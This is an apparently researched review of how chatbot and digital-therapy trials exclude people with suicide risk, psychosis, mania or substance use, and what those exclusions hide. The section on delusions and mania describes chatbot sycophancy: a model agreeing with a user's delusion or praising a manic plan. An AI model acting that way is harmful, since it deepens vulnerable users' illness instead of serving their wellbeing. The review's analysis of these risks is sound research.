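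Of the eight clinical trials, two were about substance use, two about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), one about digestive symptoms and one about young cancer survivors. The other two measured depression and anxiety. None of the 31 chatbots targeted schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, although both illnesses often begin between the ages of 15 and 39. The review's rules don't explain this gap, because Feng and colleagues accepted both clinical and nonclinical samples and any mental health outcome in the American psychiatric manual. Their result therefore suggests that hardly anyone had published trials of chatbots for either illness, at least in English, by January 2025.

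Readers can't tell from a sample's label whom a trial excluded. The Kai trial would belong with the 11 that screened for problems, yet it excluded anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. A trial that is "nonclinical" only in the loose sense may have excluded nobody. The figures show that chatbot researchers often recruit people who are unwell, but not that 61% of trials were open to people with serious conditions.

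Feng and colleagues also found that chatbots reduced overall distress more in trials with subclinical or clinical samples than in those with nonclinical ones. In two of the trials, participants who started with more severe symptoms benefited more. This may be partly because someone with a PHQ-9 score of 3 can improve by at most three points, while someone with a score of 15 can improve by up to 15. Researchers who exclude everyone with marked symptoms may therefore make their chatbot look less useful than it is. But the trials also differed in many other ways, and a larger average benefit doesn't rule out harm to a few people.

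### Trials that reviews leave out

A review's pooled results may leave out trials that enrolled patients, as the criteria of Du and colleagues showed. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of depression chatbots, also excluded trials in people with severe mental illness, but under different criteria.

| Group or chatbot type | Du and colleagues, 15 studies | Huang and colleagues, 11 trials |
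|---|---|---|
| Healthy participants | Included | Excluded, because participants had to have depression or related symptoms |
| People at risk of suicide | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | Excluded as psychotic disorders | Excluded as unrelated to depression |
| Dementia | Excluded | Excluded |
| Autism | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Rule-based chatbots | Included | Excluded |

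Huang and colleagues excluded conditions by topic. Their review covered treatments for depression, so it didn't need to include a chatbot for schizophrenia, and nothing in its criteria suggests that safety was the concern. Excluding bipolar disorder is harder to explain by topic, because most people who have it also go through periods of depression. The search terms included "mood disorder" and "affective disorder", so the search could have found a trial of a chatbot for bipolar depression, which the criteria would have excluded.

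Du and colleagues' criteria describe people instead of topics, which makes them hard to apply. Reviewers usually work with published averages, and they cannot remove one participant from an average. Suppose researchers enrolled 200 depressed adults in a trial and never asked them about suicide. Some of them probably had suicidal thoughts, but nothing in the published report would lead a reviewer to reject the trial. The criterion on suicide risk reliably excludes only trials that deliberately recruited suicidal people or reported enrolling them. The pooled result may therefore include people at risk of suicide, even though the criteria exclude them.

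Du and colleagues give a specific reason for only one of their population exclusions. They left out children under 14 because of guardian consent and ethical restrictions. They add that leaving out children and people with cognitive impairment made the included studies more consistent. They do not explain why they excluded people at risk of suicide or people with psychotic disorders. Safety is a weak reason to exclude completed trials, since pooling their results puts nobody at risk. Excluding trials in high-risk groups can also hide harm, because harm would be most likely to show up in those trials.

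The choice of trials makes the pooled results hard to apply to any particular patient. Du and colleagues found a small average benefit for depression (0.28 standard deviations) in a mixture of healthy, distressed and depressed people. Huang and colleagues found a larger benefit (0.46), but with so few trials that the data are also compatible with no benefit. The two teams also chose different kinds of chatbot and different outcome measures, so comparing their results gives little evidence about whether the benefit depends on severity. Feng and colleagues could address that question because they included every kind of sample and compared the results by sample type.

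### The reasons researchers give

Researchers often don't explain why they exclude people with mental health conditions. When they do, they usually cite safety, cleaner measurement or the purpose of the tool. Fang and colleagues found that in the 15 papers that excluded people with symptoms or diagnoses, researchers either cited safety or ethics or gave no reason.

Safety was the main reason for excluding people in the self-clone study and in Kuta and colleagues' comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT. This reason depends on a prediction that the excluded people would be more likely than others to come to harm in the study.

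Recent medication changes can also distort a trial's measurements. An antidepressant takes weeks to work, so a person who starts one just before a trial may improve during it whether or not the chatbot helps. Suppose 6 of the 60 people in a trial have just started a drug that will lower their PHQ-9 scores by five points. If five of them are assigned to the chatbot group of 30 and only one to the control group, the chatbot will look two-thirds of a point better than it is. Random assignment produces a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in five. With 600 participants and 60 new prescriptions, an error that large would almost never happen. Excluding people who have just changed medication is therefore most useful in small trials and in studies with no control group, where the drug's effect can't be separated from the chatbot's.

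The self-clone study had a similar rule for a different reason. It lasted half an hour, which was too short for a new drug to change the result much. Shirvani and colleagues worried instead that a recent change of treatment might affect people's thinking or make sensitive conversations risky for them.

Researchers may also exclude healthy people to get cleaner measurements. In two papers on stress tools for the general population, both included in the review by Fang and colleagues, researchers admitted only people with high stress because they thought calm participants would be unsuitable or would bias the data.

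Excluding people can be reasonable when a tool is meant for a limited group. Spring Health built its chatbot for adults with mild to moderate symptoms, so its researchers had reason to test it on them. Shirvani and colleagues excluded people with no current concerns because their chatbot was for talking through mild problems. Such exclusions are justified only if the researchers limit their conclusions to the same group. This reasoning does not justify excluding people with depression from a study of a tool that its designers recommend to everyone.

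The reason for excluding people matters because each reason calls for a different remedy. Researchers who exclude people for safety might be able to admit them if a clinician were on call, and those who want cleaner data could run a larger randomized trial or record who changes medication. If the tool does not suit a group, its developers would have to adapt it first. When a paper gives no reason, readers cannot tell which of these changes would allow the excluded people to take part.

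## Suicide risk as a reason for exclusion, and where the cutoff is set

Most trials of digital therapy exclude some people because of suicide risk, but the rules vary, so a student who sometimes thinks she would be better off dead can join some trials and not others. Some trials exclude anyone with a passing thought of death, others exclude only people with a plan, and a few exclude people who attempted suicide years ago. These groups differ greatly in size and in how much danger they are in. Most of what researchers know about where to set the cutoff comes from studies of online courses and smartphone apps, usually based on cognitive behavioral therapy, rather than studies of AI chatbots.

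### Grades of risk

Clinicians grade suicidal thoughts by how close the person is to acting on them. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions designed for this purpose, starts with passive thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, and moves on to active thoughts of killing oneself. Active thoughts are more serious if the person has some intent to act, and even more so if there is also a specific plan. The scale covers behavior separately, from preparations to an actual attempt.

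*The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) reports how 80 adults with body dysmorphic disorder answered these questions when they joined a trial of a smartphone app. The disorder is a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

| Grade | Participants who had ever reached it |
|---|---|
| Wish to be dead | 52 (65%) |
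| Active thoughts, nonspecific | 33 (41%) |
| Active thoughts without a plan or intent | 30 (38%) |
| Active thoughts with some intent but no specific plan | 16 (20%) |
| Active thoughts with intent and a specific plan | 11 (14%) |
| Suicide attempt | 8 (10%) |

Suicidal thoughts are unusually common in people with this disorder, so most samples would have lower percentages, but the choice of cutoff matters in other groups too. MindSpot is an Australian clinic that assesses and treats anxiety and depression remotely. According to *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals*, 2,366 of its patients (26.1% of those who completed an online assessment) reported suicidal ideation, but only 213 (2.4%) reported a suicide plan. Of those 213, 51 could not complete a satisfactory safety plan, a list of steps for getting through a crisis, and needed urgent referral. A trial that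 excluded everyone with suicidal ideation would turn away about 11 times as many of these patients as one that excluded only those with suicide plans.

An exclusion rule also needs a time window. Past suicidal thoughts and behavior are the strongest known risk factors for future ones, so some researchers exclude anyone who has ever attempted suicide. That rule would exclude a woman who attempted suicide at 19 and has had no suicidal thoughts in the ten years since, while a rule that covers only current thoughts would admit her. A review that Jaroszewski and colleagues cite found that about 70% of trials of computerized therapy for depression and anxiety excluded people for recent suicidal thoughts, and nearly 15% excluded people for a suicidal history, such as a past attempt.

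Chatbot researchers also disagree about how severe suicide risk must be to justify exclusion. The Spring Health rule against any recent suicidal thoughts would have excluded the student, while the STARS pilot's rule against imminent risk would not.

### Why item 9 is a blunt measure

The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Like the other eight, it is scored from 0 to 3, with "several days" scoring 1 and "more than half the days" scoring 2. The score doesn't measure how close the person is to acting on the thoughts.

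Scoring suicidal thoughts by how often they occur can rank people in the wrong order of risk. A student who has thought a few times that she would be better off dead scores 1. A man who has spent two evenings working out how to kill himself, and means to do it, also scores 1. A woman in constant pain who thinks nearly every day that death would be a relief, but has no wish to kill herself, scores 3, although the man is in far more danger.

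Item 9 also combines thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm, although many people who harm themselves do not want to die. Of the 80 participants with body dysmorphic disorder, 24 had injured themselves without suicidal intent, three times as many as had attempted suicide. The item has no follow-up questions about plans, intent or past attempts, which the Columbia scale covers.

Item 9 works better as a first filter. Sattler and McGovern (2024), in *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, examined the records of 1,683 patients at 33 clinics in Northern California who had answered above "not at all". The odds that these patients went on to complete the Columbia scale were more than twice as high if they had filled in the PHQ-9 online before the visit instead of at the clinic. Clinicians did pay attention to frequency. Patients who answered "nearly every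 day" had 2.4 times the odds of a psychiatry referral compared with those who answered "several days".

A trial can also screen in two steps. In the protocol for *Intensive 7-day internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for social anxiety disorder*, applicants fill in the PHQ-9, and a clinician then phones those who are otherwise eligible to assess their risk. Anyone with recent self-harm, active suicidal intent or a recent attempt is ineligible, but still gets a safety plan and referrals. This takes clinicians' time, which may be why teams that recruit thousands of people online prefer a single question.

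Item 9 is about suicide on both the Beck Depression Inventory and the PHQ-9, but the same score means different things on each. A study of digital safety plans, described in *Key Decision Points for Personalization and Customization in Self-Guided Digital Suicide Prevention*, required participants to have had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks but excluded those who scored 2 or more on the Beck item. The researchers took that score to mean a strong desire for suicide. On the PHQ-9, a 2 means only that the thoughts came on more than half the days.

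### How trials report their rules

Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of these exclusions in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. They reviewed 212 randomized trials, published from 2005 to 2024, of digital cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, anxiety and related disorders. Of these, 163 (76.9%) excluded people for suicidal thoughts or behavior. The rate was 80% in the first decade and 75% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. It did not differ significantly by disorder either. (The totals for the two decades add up to 213 trials instead of 212, too small an error to affect the comparison.)

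*Building evidence on digital psychotherapies for adults living with depression*, a review from the French epidemiology research center CRESS, found a somewhat lower figure. Suicidal ideation was an exclusion criterion in 61.8% of the trials it covered, which were registered between 2018 and 2025 and included some that had not finished or started. The two reviews counted different sets of trials, so the difference does not show that researchers have become less strict.

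Only 63 of the 163 trials (39%) reported both the measure and the threshold used to exclude people for suicide risk, which another team would need to apply the same rule. Forty-nine trials used the PHQ-9. In 88 trials (54%), the researchers did not report how many people they had excluded for suicidal thoughts or behavior.

Reporting may also be getting worse. The share of these trials that did not name the measure rose from 4 of 48 in the first decade to 28 of 115 in the second. Together, these figures imply that 131 trials named a measure, and that about half of those did not give the cutoff score. For example, the protocol for *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, a trial of a Canadian mental health website, has "being at risk for suicide", based on the PHQ-9 score, as its main exclusion criterion. The list of criteria does not include a cutoff, so it is unclear whether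 the student would qualify.

Jaroszewski and colleagues propose a framework named SAFE, after the first letters of its four parts. Researchers should screen applicants with a validated measure of suicide risk as well as a depression scale. They should assess risk regularly during the trial, because it can rise after enrollment. They should formalize and justify their thresholds before the trial begins, and ensure that their papers report the measures and thresholds.

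The first part would correct the main weakness of item 9. The third would probably change practice the most, because teams would need a reason to think that people with passive suicidal thoughts would come to harm before excluding them. SAFE does not settle where the threshold should be, and its authors call it preliminary.

The second part also leaves open what researchers should do when they find that someone has become suicidal. Under the Wellness Together Canada protocol, researchers withdraw any participant who reports suicidal thoughts at a follow-up from week 4 to week 24. If they also stop collecting that person's data, the final results will leave out some of the people who did worst, and the website will look more effective than it is.

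### Moving the cutoff by one point

Godinho, Schell and Cunningham (2021), in *Falling between the cracks*, compared two cutoffs within one trial of an online depression program. In one recruitment period, they excluded anyone who scored above 0 on item 9, so an answer of "several days" disqualified a person. In the other, they excluded only people who scored above 1. They kept the other eligibility criteria and the recruitment methods the same.

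Twice as many participants joined during the period with the looser cutoff. If the two periods were otherwise alike, about as many eligible applicants answered "several days" as "not at all", and the stricter cutoff excluded half of the people the looser one would have admitted. This estimate is rough because applicants were not randomly assigned to a cutoff. A change in the season or in how many people noticed the adverts could explain part of the difference.

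The two samples did not differ significantly in demographic or clinical characteristics, although Godinho and colleagues saw some trends. The comparison was between two periods, and the looser period also included people who had answered "not at all", so it understates any difference between people with occasional thoughts of death and the rest. For example, if people who answer "not at all" average 14 on the PHQ-9 and people who answer "several days" average 16, the strict sample would average 14 and an evenly mixed looser sample would average 15. The measured difference would be half the real one, and a small study could miss it.

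A later comparison by the same three researchers supports this explanation. *Remaining Between the Cracks* (2024) divided part of the trial's sample into people with no suicide risk and people with some, and found that the group with no risk had significantly less severe symptoms. A strict cutoff on item 9 therefore tends to exclude the more severely depressed applicants, even if its wording mentions only suicide.

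The two groups used the program at the same rate over six months, though they chose different modules. The relation between use and improvement was also similar in both. Godinho and colleagues conclude that people at risk of suicide benefit greatly from web-based programs, but this comparison can't establish that. People who use a program a lot may be more motivated or less ill than people who give up on it, and might have improved without it.

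Other teams have set the cutoff higher still. *Optimizing internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for alcohol misuse*, the protocol for a Canadian trial, excludes people for suicide risk only if they score above 2 on item 9, which means thoughts nearly every day. Staff refer excluded applicants to other services or offer them the same online course outside the trial. Offering the course suggests the researchers did not think it was dangerous for everyone they excluded.

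The next table applies the three item 9 cutoffs to the student, the man with a plan and the woman in pain. The last row shows the rule from the body dysmorphic disorder trial, which excluded people who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month, as measured with the Columbia scale.

| Exclusion rule | Student, occasional thoughts of death | Man with a plan and intent | Woman in pain, daily thoughts of death |
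|---|---|---|---|
| Item 9 above 0 | Out | Out | Out |
| Item 9 above 1 | In | In | Out |
| Item 9 above 2 | In | In | Out |
| Active thoughts in the past month | In | Out | In |

The man and the student have the same score on item 9, so no cutoff on that item can exclude him and admit her. A team that relies on item 9 alone must either exclude many people like her or risk admitting someone like him.

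### Admitting people with suicidal thoughts

Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, found 18 studies of internet-based programs for people with suicidal thoughts or behavior. Only three excluded anyone because the risk was too severe. One of them, a Dutch trial of a self-help course, excluded people who scored above 26 on the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation. A Belgian trial of the same course excluded nobody for suicide risk and used the same cutoff to decide who would get extra help. The plan was for a psychologist to phone anyone who scored above it.

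Ethics committees may be one reason other teams are stricter. About half of the 15 suicide researchers who answered a survey by Bailey and colleagues had had trouble getting ethics approval. None had encountered an adverse event attributed to their intervention. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and researchers may be reluctant to blame their own program.

Two further studies tested how people with suicidal thoughts fare when they use a program that was not designed for them. Meyerhoff, Kruzan and colleagues reanalyzed an eight-week trial of IntelliCare, a suite of 14 smartphone apps for depression and anxiety, with 301 participants. Among those who had suicidal ideation at the start, ideation decreased during the study, and depression improved about as much as it did in the other participants.

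The second result is more useful. If the apps had failed people with suicidal thoughts, their depression should have improved less than other people's, but it did not. The fall in suicidal ideation is harder to interpret because these participants all had suicidal thoughts when the study began. Such thoughts come and go, so some participants would have had fewer of them eight weeks later without any treatment.

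A fall in suicidal thoughts also does not guarantee fewer attempts. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* reports a trial of a suicide prevention app in patients recruited during a stay on a psychiatric ward. The app led to a sustained reduction in suicidal ideation but had no effect on the time to a first attempt, and the researchers stopped the trial early because it was so unlikely to show such an effect.

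### The body dysmorphic disorder trial

The trial of Perspectives, an app that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, provides the most detailed account of what admitting people at some risk of suicide involves. Participants used the app for 12 weeks, and each had a coach who phoned twice and answered text messages. The researchers admitted people with past suicide attempts, past plans, or a recent wish to be dead. They excluded people with active suicidal thoughts in the past month, very severe depression, a current severe substance use disorder, or a bipolar or psychotic disorder at any time in their lives.

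The rule on suicidal thoughts excluded four of the 107 people screened. Twenty of the 80 who enrolled had wished to be dead in the month before the trial, and a rule against any recent thoughts of death would have excluded them too.

Participants answered a weekly question about death and suicide, scored from 0 to 3. Any score above 0 brought up a message in the app with links to emergency services and a suicide hotline. The message told participants to go to an emergency room if they felt unsafe. Jaroszewski and colleagues now advise against suggesting this to everyone with suicidal thoughts, because most do not need it and it could harm some of them. A score above 1 also sent an alert to a coach and a clinician, and a clinician phoned within 24 hours to ask about plans, intent and access to means.

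During the trial, 34 participants (42.5%) gave at least one answer above 0. Of these, 24 went no higher than the answer that life felt empty or that they wondered if it was worth living, which does not mention suicide. The other ten had thoughts of death or suicide several times in a week. Nobody reported a specific plan or an attempt. Twenty participants had worse thoughts at some point than in the week before the trial, but only one had worse thoughts than ever before.

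The safety workload was modest. Eleven people set off 12 alerts, ten for thoughts of death or suicide and two for worsening symptoms. Clinicians reached all but one person within hours and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of an attempt in the near future. The remaining person kept using the app, but the team withdrew them because their symptoms had worsened and they did not respond.

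Zero attempts among 80 people is weak evidence of safety. Even if 3.7% of similar people attempted suicide over a period of this length, a group of 80 would have no attempts about one time in 20. The trial can rule out very little for people with a past attempt, because it included only eight of them. Participants also skipped more than a quarter of the weekly questions, and people may be most likely to skip them when they feel worst.

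The trial had a waitlist group, which could have shown whether the app made suicidal thoughts more or less common. But the analysis combined answers from the waitlist and app groups, so it can't separate the app's effect from the ordinary course of the illness.

The researchers also tried to predict who would have suicidal thoughts during the trial. People with a past attempt had about 11 times the odds of having such thoughts several times in a week, but the plausible range was 2 to 59, and the link was no longer significant once they adjusted for other risk factors. Even their best models were only moderately accurate. This weakens the case for relying on a strict entry rule. If nobody can reliably predict who will become suicidal, a trial needs weekly monitoring and someone to make the calls, no matter whom it excludes.

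### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about screening apply to chatbot trials with little change. Applicants answer item 9 before they use any treatment, so it fails to distinguish passive thoughts from plans whatever program is being tested. A stricter cutoff will also shrink a chatbot trial, though perhaps not by half. Chatbot researchers can also use the same monitoring. At the alert rate in the body dysmorphic disorder trial, a study of 300 people would need about 45 phone calls, which a small clinical team could handle.

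The safety results are harder to apply to chatbots. IntelliCare and Perspectives were structured apps, and Perspectives included a human coach. A rule-based chatbot such as the one in STARS is fairly similar, because its messages are fixed. But a generative chatbot could harm a suicidal user by replying badly. The two app studies provide no evidence about this risk, which researchers have begun to test with simulated patients.

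This evidence supports admitting people with passive suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt long ago to studies of a generative chatbot only if the team has separately tested how the chatbot replies to them and has a clinician on call. It does not support admitting people with current intent or a plan, because the trial with the most detailed safety record excluded them.

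## Severe mental illness, substance use and physical illness: why each group is excluded

Besides people with active suicidal thoughts, the body dysmorphic disorder trial excluded people with bipolar, psychotic or severe substance use disorders. Chatbot studies often exclude similar groups, and some also exclude people with serious physical illness. When researchers give a single reason for all these exclusions, it is usually safety. That makes sense for a man in alcohol withdrawal, who could have a seizure, but much less for a woman with breast cancer, since the main difficulty in her case is that chemotherapy can change her depression score.

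### Delusions, mania and the agreeable chatbot

A person with psychosis loses touch with reality and may hear voices or have delusions. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with complete conviction despite strong evidence against it, and that others of the same culture or religion do not share. For example, a man may be certain that his neighbors are reading his thoughts through his wifi router. Delusions are common in schizophrenia, but they also occur in severe depression and bipolar disorder.

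Mania is the high phase of bipolar disorder. For days or weeks, the person is elated or irritable and full of energy, sleeps little without feeling tired, talks fast and takes risks, such as spending their savings or quitting a job. Many people are well between episodes, like the accountant who takes lithium and scores 3 on the PHQ-9.

The main reason to exclude people in either state is danger, which with generative chatbots comes largely from the chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. It does little harm in low-stakes uses, such as getting an opinion on a cover letter.

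Suppose the man with the router asks a chatbot whether a wifi signal can pass through a human head, and the chatbot correctly says it can. He then asks what equipment would detect changes in the signal, and gets a list. Each answer may be accurate, but he takes them all as evidence for his belief. Because the chatbot bases each reply partly on the conversation so far, its later replies may gradually come to build on the premise that the neighbors are spying on him. A therapist trained to treat psychosis would ask what he had noticed, how sure he was and what else could explain it, without arguing or agreeing with him.

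A chatbot could worsen mania in a different way. For example, a woman who has slept three hours a night for a week might decide at 4 a.m. to quit her job and start an airline. A friend would be asleep or would tell her to wait, but a chatbot could praise her ambition and draft the resignation letter. The conversation would also keep her awake, and lack of sleep can itself make mania worse.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from reported cases and scripted tests, neither of which can show how often patients come to harm. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement of maladaptive beliefs, misunderstanding of AI-generated content and overstimulation among the possible harms of AI for people with schizophrenia. It cites a 2023 article in which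 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

The danger of reinforcing a delusion is much smaller with a rule-based chatbot, because it cannot compose new sentences in support of one. But if a user says his neighbors are spying on him through his router, and the next prewritten message thanks him for sharing and says that his feelings make sense, he may take that as agreement.

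### Capacity to consent

Researchers also worry that people with psychosis or mania cannot give valid consent. Capacity to consent is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person has it if they can understand what a study involves, see how it applies to them, weigh its risks and benefits, and communicate a choice.

Delusions and mania affect different parts of a person's capacity to consent. Someone with delusions may understand the consent form but believe that the police wrote it, while someone with mania may be able to list the risks but feel certain that none of them could happen to them. Neither should join a trial in that state, though both may be able to decide a month later. Most people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder can consent to a low-risk study when they are stable, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for an assessment of capacity.

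Capacity to consent is hard to check in online studies. When applicants consent by ticking a box on a web page, nobody talks to them, so the research team can't tell who is too unwell to consent that day and may exclude everyone with the diagnosis. One remedy is a short phone call in which applicants explain the study in their own words.

Capacity can also be in doubt in physical illness. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* examines capacity in people who are very ill and often distressed, and suggests that psychological or psychiatric care could help them make an informed decision. Researchers can offer help to an applicant who is struggling to decide, and ask again later.

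### Terabot: a chatbot on a psychiatric ward

Stefaniak's team enrolled people whom most chatbot studies would exclude. The 35 participants were inpatients with schizophrenia at the Institute of Psychiatry and Neurology in Warsaw. They had been hospitalized about six times on average, all took antipsychotic medication, and about half were retired or on a disability pension. But their relapse-prevention ward admits patients who are stable and in partial or complete remission.

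Most of the entry criteria concerned the patient's current state. Psychiatrists had confirmed every diagnosis before admission. Patients had to be stable enough to use the program, with no change of medication in the week before the study or during it. The researchers excluded people in an acute psychotic crisis, people taking sedatives, and people with an active addiction or a diagnosed cognitive deficit.

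Terabot is a Polish-speaking program that teaches people to manage anger, shame and fear. The team chose these three emotions after a discussion with ten inpatients on the same ward, and tried an early version on a non-clinical group to improve the program's replies. This is a good use of healthy volunteers, because it spared patients the worst early faults and still let them test the program later.

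Each patient watched a looped film of an actor in a hygiene mask and talked to Terabot through a microphone. Software converted the speech to text, used machine learning to interpret it, and replied from scenarios the team had prepared. Terabot was therefore much closer to a rule-based chatbot than to ChatGPT, and could not elaborate on a delusion.

The program lasted five days, with one 20- to 30-minute session a day. In a session on anger, Terabot asked whether the patient was willing to talk, then asked about a time when they had felt angry. If the patient couldn't think of one, it offered an example, such as coming home hungry to find no food in the house. It explained what anger does to the body and behavior, led a relaxation exercise and set homework. A facilitator with no clinical experience sat in on every session and could alert the patient's psychiatrist.

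Clinicians rated 34 of the patients before and after on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which covers 18 symptoms scored from 1 to 7. The average score per symptom went from 2.15 to 2.02, a change that could easily be due to chance. The figures make it unlikely that the average total score, which can run from 18 to 126, worsened by more than about one point. But a few patients could have got worse while others improved. There was also no control group, and everyone was getting the ward's usual treatment, including therapy groups and training in how to examine their own thinking.

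The 32 patients who completed a survey gave Terabot 4.25 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.69 for helpful exercises, but only 3.0 for understanding their emotions and 2.97 for being enjoyable to talk to. Several complained that it misunderstood them or moved on to the exercises without asking for any detail. One wrote that it was hard to be honest with a machine because "you don't know where it will go". This is a common worry about privacy, but in someone prone to paranoia it can be an early symptom, and a facilitator without clinical training might not notice the difference.

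Stefaniak and colleagues found no suicidal thoughts or worsening psychosis in the session notes and transcripts. Some patients became frustrated and raised their voices, but the researchers did not count these reactions as adverse events. They acknowledge that they did not systematically monitor adverse events and had no formal procedure for escalating them, so milder or delayed harm could have gone unrecorded.

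The study is good evidence that stable inpatients with schizophrenia can use a scripted chatbot for a week without obvious harm. It can't show that Terabot helped them, because the team did not use a standard measure of how well patients managed their emotions. It also didn't test the main fear about generative chatbots.

People with psychosis have joined larger trials of other digital treatments, some of them outside hospital. Stefaniak's team describe PRIME, an app to improve motivation that researchers tested remotely in people with recent-onset schizophrenia. They also describe gameChange, a virtual reality therapy that reduced how much patients avoided everyday situations and how distressed they felt in them. These trials show that researchers can recruit people with psychosis, although neither treatment converses freely with the user.

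The studies of Terabot, PRIME and gameChange all enrolled people with schizophrenia or related disorders. For bipolar disorder, a rule modeled on Terabot's would exclude people in a manic episode or with a recent change of medication, but admit others with the diagnosis.

### Intoxication, withdrawal and a second disorder

People with a substance use disorder keep using alcohol or another drug even though it is causing serious problems, and they often find it very hard to stop. Researchers have all three kinds of reasons to exclude them.

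An intoxicated applicant can't give valid consent, and may answer the questionnaires carelessly or forget the session. Alcohol also makes people more impulsive, so a drunk person with suicidal thoughts is more likely to act on them. Intoxication lasts only hours, so the research team can often reschedule the session.

Withdrawal happens when someone whose body has adapted to a drug stops taking it. For a heavy drinker, it can begin within hours, with shaking, sweating and anxiety. In severe cases it causes seizures or delirium, which can be fatal without treatment. A chatbot that congratulates a heavy drinker on quitting overnight could therefore endanger them. Opioid withdrawal itself is less often fatal, but people lose their tolerance during a break, and a dose they used to take can then kill them.

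In *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues (2026) argue that addiction chatbots need more cautious safety rules than other mental health chatbots. If a user asks about withdrawal or the dose of buprenorphine, a medication for opioid addiction, the chatbot should direct them to medical care instead of answering. The team also note that users may ask how to get or hide an illegal drug, a problem that rarely arises with depression.

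Substance use also complicates measurement. Withdrawal causes anxiety, restlessness and poor sleep, all of which raise scores on the GAD-7 or PHQ-9. Heavy drinking can cause a low mood that lifts after a few weeks without alcohol. If a participant stops drinking halfway through a trial of a depression chatbot, their score may improve even if the chatbot had no effect.

Many people with a substance use disorder also have depression, an anxiety disorder or another psychiatric condition. Clinicians call these co-occurring disorders, and it is often unclear which came first. A woman may drink because she is depressed and become more depressed because she drinks. A chatbot that teaches her to question gloomy thoughts but has no material on cravings would not treat her drinking, so a study might exclude her because the chatbot was not designed for that purpose. Developers can add this material.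 Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*, adapted Woebot for substance use after an earlier version had relieved symptoms of depression.

### Chatbot studies of people who use substances

Substance use is a common topic in chatbot research. *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found 28 studies published by March 2024, including seven that described plans or designs. Half were about smoking, five about alcohol, two about methamphetamine and one about both alcohol and tobacco. The other six covered several substances.

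The review's emphasis on smoking limits what it can show about safety. Nicotine withdrawal is unpleasant but doesn't cause seizures, and exclusion rules for substance use problems are rarely aimed at smokers. The evidence on smoking is fairly good. According to *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, a pooled analysis of five randomized trials found that people who used a conversational agent were 29% more likely than control groups to be abstinent after six months.

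All 13 studies in the review that tested effectiveness statistically reported a significant benefit. Such uniform results are suspicious, because some trials of even a good treatment should fail by chance, and journals are less likely to publish failures. The benefits also included softer outcomes, such as a stronger intention to quit. The share of users who found their chatbot helpful ranged from 8% to 100%, and the study with 100% had only six participants. An earlier review mentioned by Lee and colleagues left out nicotine, found only six studies and was inconclusive about whether the chatbots worked.

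A trial in people with methamphetamine or amphetamine use disorder is more relevant to safety rules. *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine*, a 2026 review, describes this six-month trial of 99 patients, some of whom used a smartphone chatbot that tracked moods and symptoms, sent reminders and supported an eight-session mindfulness course. In the chatbot group, 19.5% of urine tests were positive for methamphetamine, compared with 29.6% in the control group.

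That result is encouraging because a urine test doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. But 41% of the participants dropped out, mostly because the researchers lost contact with them or they went to prison. People who relapse are probably more likely to drop out, and the later urine samples of those who did are missing. Among those who stayed, 84% were satisfied with the program, but the researchers did not ask the ones who left.

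*Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0) for Patients* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93 inpatients with alcohol use disorder at a hospital in Fuyang, China. The researchers assigned them to usual treatment alone or with Echo, an animated therapist that speaks prewritten lines. The Echo group had ten sessions of 30 to 45 minutes over four weeks, on hospital-owned tablets. A clinician reviewed the session logs every week.

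Hospital doctors managed the danger of withdrawal by giving the patients benzodiazepines, sedatives that prevent seizures, and reducing the dose over seven to ten days. The researchers recorded no adverse events. This supports testing a scripted chatbot in people with severe alcohol problems when doctors are managing the withdrawal, but it provides little evidence about people who try to quit at home.

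After the patients went home, cravings increased in both groups, but by about two points less on a ten-point scale in the Echo group. A month after discharge, 49% of the Echo group and 70% of the control group had relapsed. By three months the rates were 72% and 74%.

Li and colleagues counted everyone they could not reach as having relapsed. Judging from their figures, after three months they had lost 21 of the 47 Echo patients but only 8 of the 46 in the control group, so this rule counted heavily against Echo. Among the patients they did reach, 50% of the Echo group and 68% of the control group had relapsed, a difference that could be due to chance. For cravings, they replaced each missing score with the patient's last recorded one, which for some patients came from their time in hospital, when cravings were low. This favors Echo, which had more missing patients, although a second analysis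 that estimated the missing scores statistically gave similar results.

The trial also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of treatment from those of stopping drinking. Patients in both groups became less stressed during their stay, which Li's team attribute mainly to the weeks without alcohol.

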